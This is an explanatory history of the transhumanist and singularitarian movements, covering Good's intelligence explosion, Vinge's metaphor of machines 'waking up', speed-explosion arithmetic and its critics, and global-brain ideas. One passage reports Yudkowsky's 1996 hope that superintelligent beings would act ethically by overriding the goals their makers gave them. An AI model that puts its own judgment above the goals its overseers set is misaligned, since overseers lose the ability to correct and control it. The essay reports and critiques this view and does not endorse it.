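# Early talk of an awakening superintelligence, and why many AI researchers dismissed it

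## Who were the transhumanists and singularitarians?

Transhumanism is the view that people may, and should, use technology to overcome human biological limits such as ageing, death and the capacity of the brain. It became an organised movement in California in the late 1980s and spread mostly by email. Some members cared mainly about longer life or space travel. Others expected machines to overtake human intelligence within a few decades, and by the end of the 1990s some of them were calling themselves singularitarians. They thought a "technological singularity" was likely, and they worked to bring it about or to make it go well. They often wrote of a superintelligence that would "wake up", sometimes in almost religious language. Most AI researchers of the time ignored or rejected this talk.

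### The groups

The word "transhumanism" is older than the movement. Bostrom (2005), in *A History of Transhumanist Thought*, traces it to the biologist Julian Huxley, who proposed it in 1957 as a name for the belief that the human species can transcend itself as a whole. Bostrom helped found one of the groups in this history, so his is an insider's account, though not a reverent one. The futurist FM-2030 (born F. M. Esfandiary) wrote in 1989 that plastic surgery, heavy use of telecommunications and constant travel were signs of the "transhuman", a person on the way to something beyond humanity. Bostrom remarks that nobody ever explained why plastic surgery and frequent flying should bring anyone closer to it.

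The modern transhumanist movement began with the magazine *Extropy*, which two graduate students, Max More and Tom Morrow, first published in August or September 1988. Goertzel (2000), an AI researcher who knew several of the people involved, writes in his critical portrait *The Extropian Creed* that they printed 50 copies. They coined "extropy" as the opposite of entropy, and More (1998) used it in *The Extropian Principles* to mean a system's intelligence, order, vitality and capacity to improve. The magazine's circle called themselves Extropians. They started an email list in 1991, held their first conference in 1994 and opened a website in 1996, which absorbed the paper magazine a year later. Bostrom dates the founding of their organisation, the Extropy Institute, to 1992, but *The Subculture*, an online history of the group, gives 1990. The institute was small, and More recalled in a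 comment on the Roots of Progress newsletter that the two students started it "with no money".

Most Extropians were libertarians, many of them radical, and their politics set them apart from other technological optimists as much as their interest in machines did. Some took new names, such as MP-Infinity and Skye D'Aureous. *The Tomorrow People* (McClellan, 1995), an article in the British newspaper *The Observer*, described them in its headline matter as a "boundlessly optimistic Californian cult" that wanted to privatise the oceans and the air.

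Bostrom and the British philosopher David Pearce founded the World Transhumanist Association in early 1998. They wanted an organisation that was open to transhumanists of all political views and that academics could respect. More than fifty people commented on drafts of its founding FAQ. The association also published an online scholarly journal.

The singularitarians came out of the Extropian circle. Eliezer Yudkowsky, then about twenty, ran a "Singularitarian" email list, and discussions there led to the Singularity Institute, which later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. On 1 September 1999, in *History of ExI and Foresight?*, Yudkowsky (1999) was still asking the Extropians how to set up such an organization and who had paid for theirs. The institute was founded in 2000, and a year after Yudkowsky's questions Goertzel was writing about it as an active organization. Its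 first project was "seed AI", a moderately intelligent program that could make itself smarter by rewriting its own code. In a later statement of purpose, the institute instead emphasized making the consequences of an intelligence explosion good. In the early 2000s Yudkowsky also ran SL4, a list for people already comfortable with the most extreme futurist ideas. It was named after "shock level 4", the top of a scale he had devised for how startling such ideas are.

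None of these groups was large. The Extropians grew from a few dozen people to a couple of hundred around the time the institute began. Goertzel says the magazine had several thousand subscribers before it moved to the web, and Bostrom says the World Transhumanist Association had about 3,000 members in more than 100 countries by 2005. Those last two figures can't be compared to measure growth, because subscribing to a magazine takes less commitment than joining an association.

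### Who took part

Goertzel called the Extropians "computer geeks and general high-tech freaks". Their email list drew programmers, students and some serious cryptographers. CryptoCoinsNews names Hal Finney, who worked on the early development of the encryption program PGP, along with Nick Szabo and Wei Dai. Many Extropians shared an interest in science fiction. The ten books they recommended to newcomers included two works of fiction, Ayn Rand's *Atlas Shrugged* and Marc Stiegler's *The Gentle Seduction*, as well as books by Richard Dawkins on genes and Eric Drexler on nanotechnology. The movement also included a few established academics and overlapped somewhat with AI research. Goertzel lists Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, among the well-known names behind it.

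Eight people recur in the story:

- Max More, a British-born philosopher who changed his name from Max O'Connor, co-founded the Extropy Institute and wrote the first definition of transhumanism in its modern sense.
- Vernor Vinge taught in the mathematics department of San Diego State University, wrote science fiction and gave the singularity its name.
- Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, wrote *Mind Children* and told an interviewer in 1993 that people would be "left behind like the second stage of a rocket".
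- Robin Hanson, an economist who proposed betting markets in ideas, was "chief among the thinkers" of the Extropian magazine in the eyes of The Observer.
- Anders Sandberg was a neuroscience student in Sweden in the late 1990s, and one of the list's more thoughtful regulars.
- Nick Bostrom, a Swedish philosopher, co-founded the World Transhumanist Association and later ran the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford.
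- Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught writer on AI, was the leading figure of the Singularity Institute.
- Ray Kurzweil, an inventor, brought the singularity to a popular readership with *The Singularity Is Near* (2005).

### Superintelligence and the intelligence explosion

A superintelligence is an intellect far beyond the best humans in nearly every field. The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, requires a machine to be at least as far above the most intelligent human as that human is above a mouse.

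The main argument for expecting such a thing is a generation older than the Extropians, and it came from an eminent academic. I. J. Good was a British statistician who had worked with Alan Turing during the war. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, reasoned roughly as follows:

1. Suppose that someone builds a machine that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any person, however clever.
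2. Designing machines is one of those activities.
3. The machine can therefore design better machines than people can. Since people designed it, it can design one better than itself.
4. The next machine can do the same, and so can the one after that. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion", which would leave human intelligence far behind.

Good concluded that the first such machine would be the last invention people would ever need to make, provided that it "is docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Vinge kept this proviso when he quoted the passage in 1993, but Bostrom in 2005 and Chalmers in 2010 both ended the quotation just before it.

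Good (1962), in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, had offered a reason based on cost why someone would reach the first step. He argued that the hard part is to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. A machine with that of a human baby would then cost many times more, but a baby Newton would cost only a little more than an ordinary baby. Good made a similar point in reply to the engineer B. V. Bowden, who had said on television that nobody needs a machine as intelligent as a man, because there is an easier and more usual way to make human brains. Good agreed that such a machine would be uneconomical, but answered that perhaps double the price would buy ultraintelligence. The price was a guess, and so were his dates, which were 1978 in the 1962 essay and "more probable than not" within the twentieth century in the later one.

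The argument depends mostly on its fourth step. Even if each machine can design a better one, it may not be much better, or come soon. Yudkowsky later compared the process to a nuclear chain reaction, which grows only if each event sets off, on average, more than one other. If each improvement in intelligence leads to another half its size, the total gain is only twice the first improvement (1 + ½ + ¼ and so on), and the process dies out. If the ratio is above one, the process continues until it meets a physical limit. Good gave no argument that the ratio is above one. The question is still open, and Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* now considers it separately for software, chip design and chip production.

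Chalmers separates this from a "speed explosion", which the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff described in 1985. Suppose that computers double in speed for every two years of work by their designers, and that the designers are themselves programs running on those computers. The first doubling takes two years, the second takes one year, the third takes six months, and so on. The intervals add up to four years, at which point speed would in theory be infinite. Physical limits rule out infinite speed, but not necessarily a very large increase. A machine could also become much faster without becoming cleverer, and neither explosion implies the other.

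### The word "singularity"

In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function stops behaving normally, as 1/*x* does at zero. The mathematician John von Neumann seems to have been the first to apply the word to history. In the memorial article *John von Neumann*, his friend and colleague Ulam (1958) recalls a conversation about accelerating technology, which appeared to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race" beyond which human affairs could not go on as before. Ulam was paraphrasing, in a single sentence that does not mention intelligent machines.

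According to the *Singularity* entry in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction, Vinge first used the phrase "technological singularity" on a panel in 1982 and published the idea in *Omni* magazine in January 1983. In the magazine, he compared the coming of greater-than-human intelligence to the centre of a black hole. He also complained, as a novelist, that it had made realistic stories about the far future impossible. He said that to set one more than a century ahead, a writer needed a nuclear war in between to slow progress.

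The essay most later writers cite is Vinge's *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), a talk for a NASA-sponsored symposium. Vinge named four routes to superhuman intelligence: computers, large networks that might "wake up" together with their users, close links between people and machines, and biological improvement of the brain. He wrote that he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He considered it the essence of the singularity, whereas von Neumann appeared to have had ordinary progress in mind. Kurzweil's 2005 book, which stressed exponential trends in technology, then brought the word "singularity" to a much wider public.

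By that time people were using "singularity" to mean different things. Hibbert, Eder and colleagues, in *Selected Items from the Extropianism FAQ*, used it for the moment when technological progress is fastest, before physical limits slow it down. They gave about 2035 as the most common guess and supported it with a calculation. They estimated that a brain handles 10<sup>17</sup> bits a second, and that for the cost of one engineer, a company in 1998 could buy computers that handled about 2 × 10<sup>12</sup>, or one 50,000th as much. If computing power doubled every two years, computers would close that gap in about 32 years. The arithmetic is correct, but it covers only hardware, and Chalmers thought the real bottleneck was finding the right algorithms.

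Yudkowsky tried to clear up the confusion in a 2007 post on the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's blog. He distinguished three schools of thought, each with a modest core claim and a stronger one.

| School | Core claim | Strong claim | Main advocate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change | Technology feeds on itself, so the past understates future change | Change follows smooth curves, and one can date new inventions from them | Kurzweil |
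| Event horizon | Minds smarter than ours will make the future stranger than most science fiction | Nobody can predict anything beyond that point | Vinge |
| Intelligence explosion | Smarter minds can make themselves smarter still | The feedback runs away and soon produces superintelligence | Good, Yudkowsky |

The core claims support one another, but the strong claims conflict. Anyone who extends today's curves to predict the year 2099 denies both that the future is unpredictable after superhuman AI and that progress will suddenly run faster than the curves. Yudkowsky also dismissed the Extropian definition, since nothing follows from the fact that progress has a fastest moment. He complained of a "dreaded fourth meaning", common among people who had heard of the subject at third hand, that some crazy nerds think something huge is going to happen and that it is a "geek religion".

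### Writing for an email list

Good presented the ideas behind his 1965 paper in talks in October 1962 and January 1963, finished a draft that April and amended it in May 1964. The published paper has a bibliography of about a hundred works. Academic publishing generally moves at about this pace. An author expects editors and specialist readers to ask for definitions and evidence, so tries to meet their objections before anyone else sees the text.

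Messages to the Extropians' list went straight to everyone on it. When an editor at *Wired* magazine asked in June 1999 why people still had no life extension or personal flying machines, Michael Lorrey (1999) replied at 9:03 one morning with a set of opinions and recommendations, and Brian Williams (1999) followed at 1:43 the same afternoon. One archive, *An interactive version of the extropians mailing list*, holds 256,000 messages from twenty years, or about 35 a day. Objections came only after a message was published, from people who already knew the vocabulary, so writers had little reason to define terms or tone down a bold sentence that friends would enjoy. The habit carried over into the FAQ, where the answer on cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them) opens with the line "Being frozen is the second-worst thing that can happen to you." The writer was joking, but also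 meant that the worst thing is to die without being frozen.

Bostrom writes that the quality of the lists varied, "putting it mildly", but that the best discussions were in some respects far ahead of anything in books or journals. Some outside support for this praise comes from the novelist Charles Stross, who, according to More, credited years of reading the list for the ideas in *Accelerando*. But scholars who wanted to check or cite the good discussions had to find them among the rest, and online texts could change status without notice. For example, Yudkowsky predicted a singularity by 2021 in a 1996 web essay. When Chalmers discussed the essay in a philosophy journal fourteen years later, it was still online but labelled "obsolete".

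## What did writers mean when they said a superintelligence would wake up?

Writers who described the arrival of machine intelligence as a mind waking up could mean at least four things: that machines would suddenly become far more capable, that they would become conscious, that many separate parts would become a single agent, or that something of cosmic or moral importance would happen. Each claim needs its own kind of evidence. The claim about capability had much more support than the others. It had a worked-out argument behind it, which applies equally well to machines that experience nothing.

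### The language of Vinge's essay

Vinge used the words "awake", "wake up" or "wakened" five times in his 1993 talk, *The Coming Technological Singularity*. He put three of them in quotation marks, so he seems to have known that he was using a metaphor. Two appear in his list of four routes to superhuman intelligence, which includes computers that are "awake" and networks that "wake up" together with their users. He did not use the word for the other two routes, which start from people who are already awake.

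He thought the event would probably come as a surprise, perhaps even to the researchers responsible, and he imagined one of them protesting, "But all our previous models were catatonic! We were just tweaking some parameters". A catatonic patient neither moves nor responds. In the joke, the earlier programs had nearly everything a mind needs but did nothing with it until a small change of settings made one of them work. He added that if networked computers were by then in most everyday objects, "it may seem as if our artifacts as a whole had suddenly wakened".

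Vinge also described a future with no singularity, in which engineers would fail to automate the design of ever more complex hardware and performance would begin to level off in the early 2000s. Computers would be very powerful, but "nothing would ever 'wake up'" and there would be no runaway growth in intelligence. People would probably see the period as a golden age, although it would also be the end of progress. Elsewhere he wrote of an Internet that wakes up along with all mankind, and admitted that one could regard this as a nightmare. He closed with a line from the physicist Freeman Dyson, who defined God as "what mind becomes when it has passed beyond the scale of our comprehension".

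### Four claims in one metaphor

Vinge's sentence about networks can carry all four meanings. He wrote that they and their users "may 'wake up' as a superhumanly intelligent entity".

| Claim | The sentence in plain terms | Evidence that would bear on it |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | Networks and their users may soon solve problems that no person or team can solve now | Their results on hard problems, compared with those of the best people, and how quickly the results improve |
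| Consciousness | A network may begin to have experiences of its own | A well-supported theory of which physical systems have experiences, and a check of whether the network is one of them |
| Unity | Separate computers and people may come to act as one agent | Shared memory and goals, consistent decisions, and much more communication within the system than across its edge |
| Importance | The event may rank with the origin of humanity, or produce a being of far greater worth | For its effects, the history that follows; for its worth, a moral argument |

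Any of these can be true without the rest. In 1993, as Vinge noted, chess programs could already beat almost every human player, but that was no reason to think they enjoyed winning. A newborn baby is conscious but can do very little. A company can pursue one goal for decades through thousands of employees, but hardly anyone thinks the company itself feels anything. The printing press changed history without being conscious.

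Nearly all the signs Vinge listed of an approaching singularity were signs of growing capability, and he proposed no comparable sign that a machine had become conscious. Machines would take over higher and higher levels of work, until technological unemployment became real. Radical ideas would become commonplace faster, and he thought the time this took had already fallen from decades to about eighteen months. In 1998 he added that if engineers of very large systems gave up fully predictable programs for methods closer to biology, he would take it as a "powerful clue" that the singularity was coming.

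That last suggestion comes from an online discussion that Hanson organised about the essay. In his replies, Vinge gave up much of what the metaphor implied. He reduced his position to two points, neither of which involved waking: superhuman intelligence was plausible if technical progress continued for another few years, and it would bring forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable" than those of the past. He also suggested that the self-aware part of a superhuman being might be no greater than a human mind, even though the being would be far more capable than a human. Such a being would resemble a person with extraordinarily good intuition. Vast machinery outside its awareness would sort and combine information, and a fairly ordinary mind would decide what to do.

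After these concessions, Hanson accepted that Vinge did not literally mean "unknowable", but they had less left to discuss. In a passage that Lorrey quoted on the Extropians' list, Hanson gave up on a focused debate and complained that Vinge seemed to mean only that "big changes will come when we get superhumans".

The awakening also no longer had to be sudden. In *Technological Singularity*, a reprint of the essay with notes from 2003, Vinge (2013) distinguished a "hard takeoff", which takes a few hundred hours, from a "soft takeoff", which takes decades or perhaps more than a century. A transition that lasts a century has no moment at which anything wakes up. In 1998 Vinge had expected a very fast transition but hoped for a slow one, because it would be safer.

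### The speed explosion, step by step

The best-developed argument for a sudden jump in capability appeared on the Extropians' list in November 1996. Yudkowsky had written that smarter beings could invent still smarter ones, so that everything "goes to infinity". Hanson answered that getting smarter might become harder so quickly that each step took longer than the one before. On 16 November Yudkowsky replied that greater speed alone would be enough. Two days later, in *Sites*, Yudkowsky (1996) announced a web essay, *Staring into the Singularity*, written to "forcibly drive home the utter incomprehensibility of beings smarter than human". But other people quoted a different part of the essay, a version of the speed explosion that Solomonoff had described in 1985, in which programs design faster computers and then run on them.

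Papworth's blog post *Eliezer S. Yudkowsky and Singularity* (2005) quotes the opening. Its first statement, that computing speed doubles every two years, roughly summarised the industry's record and is often called Moore's law. The second statement changes this to two years *of work*, because the doubling comes from the designers' labour. The third changes it to two *subjective* years of work, because programs on a faster computer do more work in a year.

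The argument depends only on how much design work gets done, so it would apply equally to programs with no inner life, even though the word "subjective" suggests experience.

If programs match human designers at the start, the doublings crowd in before the four-year mark:

| Doubling | Time it takes | Time left before the four-year mark | Speed afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 2 years | 2 years | 2 times |
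| 2nd | 1 year | 1 year | 4 times |
| 3rd | 6 months | 6 months | 8 times |
| 10th | 34 hours | 34 hours | about 1,000 times |
| 20th | 2 minutes | 2 minutes | about 1,000,000 times |

After *n* doublings, 4(1 − 1/2<sup>*n*</sup>) years have passed. If *t* is the number of years so far, the speed at each doubling is 4/(4 − *t*) times its starting value. At *t* = 4 the formula divides by zero, which mathematicians call a singularity. If speed had instead doubled every two years, it would only have quadrupled by then.

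Turning this into a date requires an estimate of when computers will match the brain, and Yudkowsky's date of 2021 rested on one. *Nanotechnology*, a message in the list's archive from November 1996, assumed that the brain performs 10<sup>17</sup> operations a second and a computer of the time 10<sup>12</sup>. Closing that gap takes about seventeen doublings, or twenty-five years at eighteen months each. With the faster doubling time, the explosion takes three years rather than four, so *Nanotechnology* put the date at about 2025. In the passage that Hanson copied from Yudkowsky's essay in 1998, computers reach human level only around 2035.

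Guesses about the brain's power varied far more widely than these dates suggest. Vinge described a workshop in August 1992 at which a minority thought the largest computers were within a factor of a thousand of the brain. Another minority suspected that single neurons compute so much that the gap might be a factor of ten billion. If computer speed doubles every two years, the gap would close in twenty years on the first estimate and sixty-six on the second.

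### Objections to the speed explosion

Papworth compared Yudkowsky's numbers to the old joke that, at the current rate of growth, Elvis impersonators would make up a third of the world's population by 2019. The joke applies to anyone who merely extends a curve, but Yudkowsky had also described a mechanism that would produce the curve, which his critics could examine.

In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, Bostrom explains why computing power cannot grow exponentially for ever. He cites the Bekenstein bound, an upper limit on how much information a given volume can hold with a given amount of energy. Even a civilisation that spread at the speed of light would gain volume only as the cube of time, which is too slow to sustain exponential growth. Chalmers, however, thinks human brains are unlikely to be anywhere near the physical limits. Vinge said in 1998 that he had never meant that anything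 would become infinite. Manufacturing speed is a more mundane limit. In the last row of the table, the designers have two minutes to plan a new generation of computers, manufacture it and move into it, but faster thinking does not by itself make a factory run faster.

A more damaging objection concerns the step from "years" to "years of work". On 17 November 1996, William Kitchen pointed out that engineers already used computers to lay out and simulate circuits, and that the number of engineers had grown considerably. Each generation of machines was therefore already helping to design the next, without an explosion. Kitchen expected dramatic progress at a roughly steady rate. Damien Sullivan raised the same point two years later and saw no reason for growth to be explosive rather than exponential. Eugene Leitl doubted even the starting assumption, because memory bandwidth was hardly rising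 and chip-making was approaching its limits.

If each doubling takes *r* times as much work as the one before, the intervals add up to 4/(2 − *r*) years, provided that *r* is less than 2. Yudkowsky assumed that *r* is 1, which gives four years. If *r* is 1.5, the total is eight years. If *r* is 2, each doubling takes two years, which is ordinary exponential growth, and if *r* is above 2, each doubling takes longer than the last. The outcome therefore depends on how quickly the work gets harder, which was Hanson's original question.

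Hanson returned to the subject in September 1998, calling the passage the closest thing he had seen to a coherent argument for explosive economic growth. But he did not think that computers had improved faster in proportion to the number of people developing them, and he asked whether anyone had figures. Yudkowsky replied that he had meant the passage as an illustration of positive feedback, "not a technical argument", and that it did not describe a plausible situation as it stood. He still considered it a minimum case, because it left out nanotechnology, quantum computing and gains in intelligence. Hanson answered that a minimum also needs a defence. Yudkowsky had confidence in his rough models but refused to "disguise them with impressive mathematical uniforms they are not entitled to wear". This was honest, but it left readers with little to check. Earlier that day he had written that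 he expected the singularity because "I, personally, think I can do it."

Writers also distinguished speed from intelligence. Hanson had written in 1996 that "computer power does not equal smartness". Kitchen replied that the two did not need to be equal, because the scenario begins with machines already as intelligent as people. Vinge had been less impressed by speed alone, which he called "weak superhumanity". He asked whether running a dog's mind very fast for "a thousand years of doggy living" would ever add up to a human insight.

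Getting to the starting point is a software problem, and by 2003 Vinge thought this was the strongest argument against the singularity. He proposed a half-joking "Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law", which holds that the effectiveness of software grows only with the logarithm of hardware power. A millionfold increase in hardware power, or twenty doublings, would then improve software by only twenty equal steps.

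Computer chess looks like an example. According to a blog post from Princeton CITP, a technology policy centre, the ratings of chess programs rose in almost a straight line for more than thirty years while computing power grew exponentially. But the rating scale is logarithmic. Every 100 points multiply a player's odds of winning by about 1.8, so a straight line in ratings means exponential growth in the odds of beating a fixed opponent. Whether progress looks slow or explosive depends partly on the scale, and the Extropians had not agreed on one for intelligence. Greg Burch, a list member, thought the concept was too poorly understood for the rigorous analysis Hanson wanted, but Hanson thought there were plenty of reasonable ways to make it precise.

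### From speed to self-improvement

In *Singularity Analysis*, Yudkowsky (1998) replaced the argument from doubling times with a better one, about a program that rewrites its own code on fixed hardware. A gain in intelligence lets the program make its code more efficient, which makes it more intelligent on the same machine. The program passes what he called the "Transcend Point" when each gain leads to another at least as large, a condition he later compared to a nuclear chain reaction.

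Yudkowsky expected the process to stall until the program understood its own architecture, and then to "snap" upwards past human level. He cited EURISKO, an earlier AI program that could not extend itself to new subjects, as a precedent for the stall. Max More had doubted that human-level AI would lead quickly to superintelligence. Yudkowsky first strengthened this objection by noting that people are all of roughly similar intelligence, so perhaps every kind of mind gets stuck at about that level. He then replied that brains do not redesign themselves, because genes determine their design. The level at which human brains stopped is therefore weak evidence about a program that can rewrite its own design.

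That is a good reply to the comparison with people, but it does not show that the gains would be large enough to keep the process going. Yudkowsky conceded several times that More could be right. His much later paper, *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, still found that there had been "very little attempt" to treat Good's idea formally, and identified the return on reinvested intelligence as the main issue.

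Chalmers had by then set out an argument that involves neither infinity nor waking. By "AI" he means a machine at least as intelligent as an average human, by "AI+" one more intelligent than any human, and by "AI++" a superintelligence. The argument goes like this:

1. People will build AI before long.
2. Once AI exists, AI+ will follow soon.
3. Once AI+ exists, AI++ will follow soon.
4. AI++ will therefore exist before too long.

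"Before long" means within centuries and "soon" means within decades. The premises hold only if nothing, such as a disaster, a lack of interest or a deliberate ban, stops intelligent beings from using their abilities. Chalmers supports the first premise partly by arguing that the brain is a machine, that people will eventually be able to simulate it closely, and that the simulation would behave as intelligently as the original. Good's reasoning supports the third premise.

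The software problem mainly affects Chalmers's first premise and its timing. Hanson's point about growing difficulty affects the third, and physical limits matter only if they are not far above human intelligence. Chalmers also has to assume that the intelligence of different systems can be compared. In one of his examples, each new machine is twice as fast as the last and 10% more intelligent. If such a ratio of intelligence is meaningful, the machine after twenty generations would be a million times faster but less than seven times as intelligent.

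For the purposes of his argument, Chalmers measures intelligence entirely by behaviour. Vinge wrote that the singularity might never happen if either the physicist Roger Penrose or the philosopher John Searle was right about machine minds, but by Chalmers's measure, Vinge was mistaken about Searle. Penrose argued that no computer can reproduce human thinking, which does count against building superhuman intelligence on ordinary computers. Searle argued that a machine could behave just like a person and still have no mind. If he was right, superintelligent machines might understand and feel nothing, but they would still transform the world.

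### The "Perceptual Transcend"

Yudkowsky also tried to say what greater intelligence would consist of. On 3 December 1996, during a quarrel over whether some Extropians were worshipping the singularity, he offered the list a "technical definition" of smartness, covering what a mind finds obvious, what it finds obvious in retrospect, what it can invent and what it can comprehend. In his account, a mind takes the ideas that are simple for it, its "semantic primitives", and combines them into larger "semantic structures". A "Perceptual Transcend" happens when "the semantic structures of one generation become the semantic primitives of the next". He wrote that after one such change, a mind could take in all of human knowledge in a flash, as people now take in a picture.

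Learning to read is a modest example. A child puts letters together to make a word, while a practised reader sees the whole word at once. Psychologists can time both readers, so they can test a small version of the idea.

Nobody could have measured the full version, because Yudkowsky gave no procedure for telling a mind's primitives from its structures. The definition also requires *everything* that was comprehensible to become obvious in retrospect, and nobody can list everything that a mind could comprehend. He wrote that the difference between the obvious and the obvious in retrospect was "somewhat like the difference between P and NP". In computer science, P is roughly the class of problems that a computer can solve quickly, and NP is the class whose solutions it can check quickly. Both have exact definitions, based on how the number of steps grows with the size of the problem. Yudkowsky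 specified neither steps nor sizes, so the comparison made his definition sound more technical without making it more precise.

He admitted that he had invented the idea in "maybe thirty seconds". He left open whether such a mind could have new kinds of thought, and mentioned a worst case in which machines automate all progress with "no conscious creativity being involved". The speed explosion was a cruder idea, but unlike the Perceptual Transcend, it included a number that people could compare with the history of the computer industry, and they began doing so within a day.

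### What supported the other three claims

Vinge gave no argument that superhuman machines would be conscious. He reported that participants in the 1992 workshop "How We Will Build a Machine that Thinks" generally agreed that minds could exist in something other than living tissue, but he acknowledged that the workshop had not attracted many sceptics. He also noted that AI researchers were themselves attacking the notion of self-awareness. Chalmers does argue that a system that copies the brain's internal computational structure, and not just its behaviour, would also be conscious. If he is right, simulated brains would be conscious, but this does not settle whether the Internet or a machine that works on other principles would be.

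In *Singularity Analysis*, Yudkowsky used the word "consciousness" for something closer to general reasoning. He expected an AI to combine "human consciousness" with fast computation, and imagined the chess champion Garry Kasparov joined to the chess computer Deep Blue. Kasparov would wonder how to get a queen to a certain square, and the machine would examine a million moves in a fraction of a second. The advantage comes from knowing what to search for and searching fast, and the combined player would have it even if it felt nothing.

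Vinge relied on analogies to support the idea that many parts could become one agent. He credited the "group mind" of Usenet, an early system of online discussion groups, with keeping computer systems from breaking down under their own complexity. He also cited the biologist Lynn Margulis, who argued that cooperation between organisms was a great driving force in evolution. But Usenet's users could help one another run computers without becoming a single agent. Some of Vinge's own speculation also pointed away from a single, stable mind, since he imagined beings that copied and merged pieces of themselves, and selves that grew or shrank to suit the problem. He suggested that one might distinguish self from others by the bandwidth of the connections between them. An engineer could measure that bandwidth, but Vinge did not develop the idea.

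The claim of importance was better supported when it was about effects. Vinge compared the singularity with the rise of humanity. Animals adapt no faster than natural selection allows, but people can try out possibilities in their heads and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. Machines that could do this even faster would be another step of the same kind. If the claim about capability is true, it is reasonable to expect enormous effects whether or not anything wakes up.

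Moral worth is a separate question. Dyson's definition of God applies only to a mind beyond human comprehension, so a mind that is just "less understandable" doesn't meet it. Vinge didn't assume that the outcome would be good. He thought human extinction was possible, and that the new era would be too different to fit ordinary ideas of good and evil.

Yudkowsky was more hopeful in 1996. He argued that people pursue most goals for the sake of other goals, so a mind that questioned all its goals would look for one that justified itself. He thought that such a goal, if it existed, would be the same for everyone. Superintelligent beings would find it, and would act ethically as long as it could override the goals their makers had given them. But such a goal may not exist, and a mind could recognise one without adopting it. By 1998 Yudkowsky gave "moderate probability" to a superintelligence deciding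 that all goals were worthless and ceasing to act.

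## Where did the idea of a planetary mind come from?

Vinge's idea of a network waking up together with its users belongs to a tradition much older than the Internet. Philosophers had compared society to a living body since antiquity, and in the 1930s and 1940s several writers extended the comparison to include a brain. H. G. Wells meant a reference work by this, the priest Pierre Teilhard de Chardin meant a spiritual union of humanity, and two researchers in Brussels in the 1990s meant a web of documents whose links adapt to their readers. Of these, only the Brussels researchers built and tested something, which was a network of 150 words.

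### Spencer, Wells and Teilhard

The Victorian philosopher Herbert Spencer held that society is an organism, because it grows and its parts become more specialised and more dependent on one another. But he thought the likeness did not extend to the mind. *Conceptions of a Global Brain*, a history of the idea by Francis Heylighen, one of its main advocates, quotes Spencer's reason. In an animal, consciousness belongs to a small part of the body, but in a society it is "diffused throughout the aggregate". Each person feels, and no separate organ feels for all of them. Anyone who argues for a planetary mind has to explain what would change this.

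Wells's World Brain was an encyclopaedia. According to History of Information's *H. G. Wells and the "World Brain" or "World Encyclopedia"*, he proposed it in a lecture at the Royal Institution in London on 20 November 1936. In *World Brain*, Wells (1937) described earlier encyclopaedias as works "for gentlemen by gentlemen". He wanted a large permanent staff to keep an index of all human knowledge up to date and open to everyone. In a passage on organism.earth's *Herbert George Wells* page, he told specialists in documentation that they were starting to build "a sort of cerebrum for humanity", which would hold a memory and a perception of current reality for the whole human race.

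Only the staff and readers would think in Wells's scheme, but he expected it to give people a common purpose and lead to world peace. Heylighen thinks that Wikipedia comes close to the memory Wells imagined, though not to an active, autonomous brain.

Teilhard, a French palaeontologist and Jesuit, expected humanity to become a planetary mind. He started from a "law of complexity-consciousness", by which living things become more conscious as the connections among their parts multiply. He thought the human brain was the furthest this process had gone within one body, and that human beings would next become the parts themselves. In *The Formation of the Noosphere*, Teilhard (1947) described a new "envelope of thinking substance" growing around the planet, above the layer of living things. He called it the noosphere, from the Greek word for mind. Economic and mental ties would tighten until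 humanity formed "no more than a single vast grain of thought on the cosmic scale". The process would end in what he called the Omega Point, which he identified with Christ.

In the same essay, Teilhard promised never to leave "the plane of scientific thought". But nobody could check his law, because nobody had a way to measure consciousness separately from complexity. The law also didn't explain why connections between conscious beings should produce another conscious being, rather than just many well-connected ones. The Vatican suppressed his views, and his main works came out only after his death in 1955. Julian Huxley, the biologist who proposed the word "transhumanism", wrote the introduction to the English edition of *The Phenomenon of Man*. Teilhard had borrowed one of his best-known phrases from Huxley, that humankind is evolution becoming conscious of itself.

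### Russell's ten billion

The British physicist Peter Russell coined the term "global brain" in his 1982 book *The Awakening Earth*, published eleven years before Vinge's essay. A later edition was called *The Global Brain Awakens*. Russell was interested in Eastern religions and hoped that meditation would help people live and work together more closely.

According to *The Global Brain as an Emergent Structure from the Worldwide Computing Network* (Mayer-Kress and Barczys, 1995), he also argued that a new level of organisation has appeared several times in evolution when about ten billion units became tightly but flexibly connected. A simple cell such as *E. coli* has roughly that many atoms, and the human cortex, the outer part of the brain that handles perception and thinking, has roughly that many nerve cells. The world had 5.7 billion people in 1994, so the next level might be near.

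Heylighen called this a coarse analogy and objected that the brain has about 100 billion nerve cells, not ten billion. The objection is a little unfair, since the argument concerned only the cortex. Later counts found about 16 billion nerve cells there and 86 billion in the whole brain. But those counts also weaken the argument. About 69 billion of the cells are in the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain that helps to coordinate movement. It has about four times as many nerve cells as the cortex, but people born without one are conscious and can hold a conversation. A large number of connected cells is evidently not enough to produce consciousness, even in a brain.

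Mayer-Kress and Barczys included computers as well as people in the planetary mind. They compared a user with a workstation to a nerve cell, and a message to a signal between cells. They noted that any two cells in the cortex are only a few steps apart, and argued that people are nearly as close. If everyone knows a hundred people, and no two people's acquaintances overlap, a chain of five phone calls can reach 100<sup>5</sup>, or ten billion, people. If everyone knows only ten, it takes ten calls. These figures are optimistic because real acquaintances overlap a great deal. Short chains do exist, and they make it easy to find an expert, but they don't turn the caller and the expert into one person.

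The paper also proposed an observable sign of a global brain, which was unusual in this literature. When an animal perceives something, large groups of its nerve cells fire in brief synchronised bursts, and Mayer-Kress and Barczys predicted similar bursts on the Internet as the global brain developed. But millions of people also go online at the same moment when a famous person dies or a football match ends, and each may be reacting separately, so such bursts could occur without a global brain.

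### Minds the size of the universe

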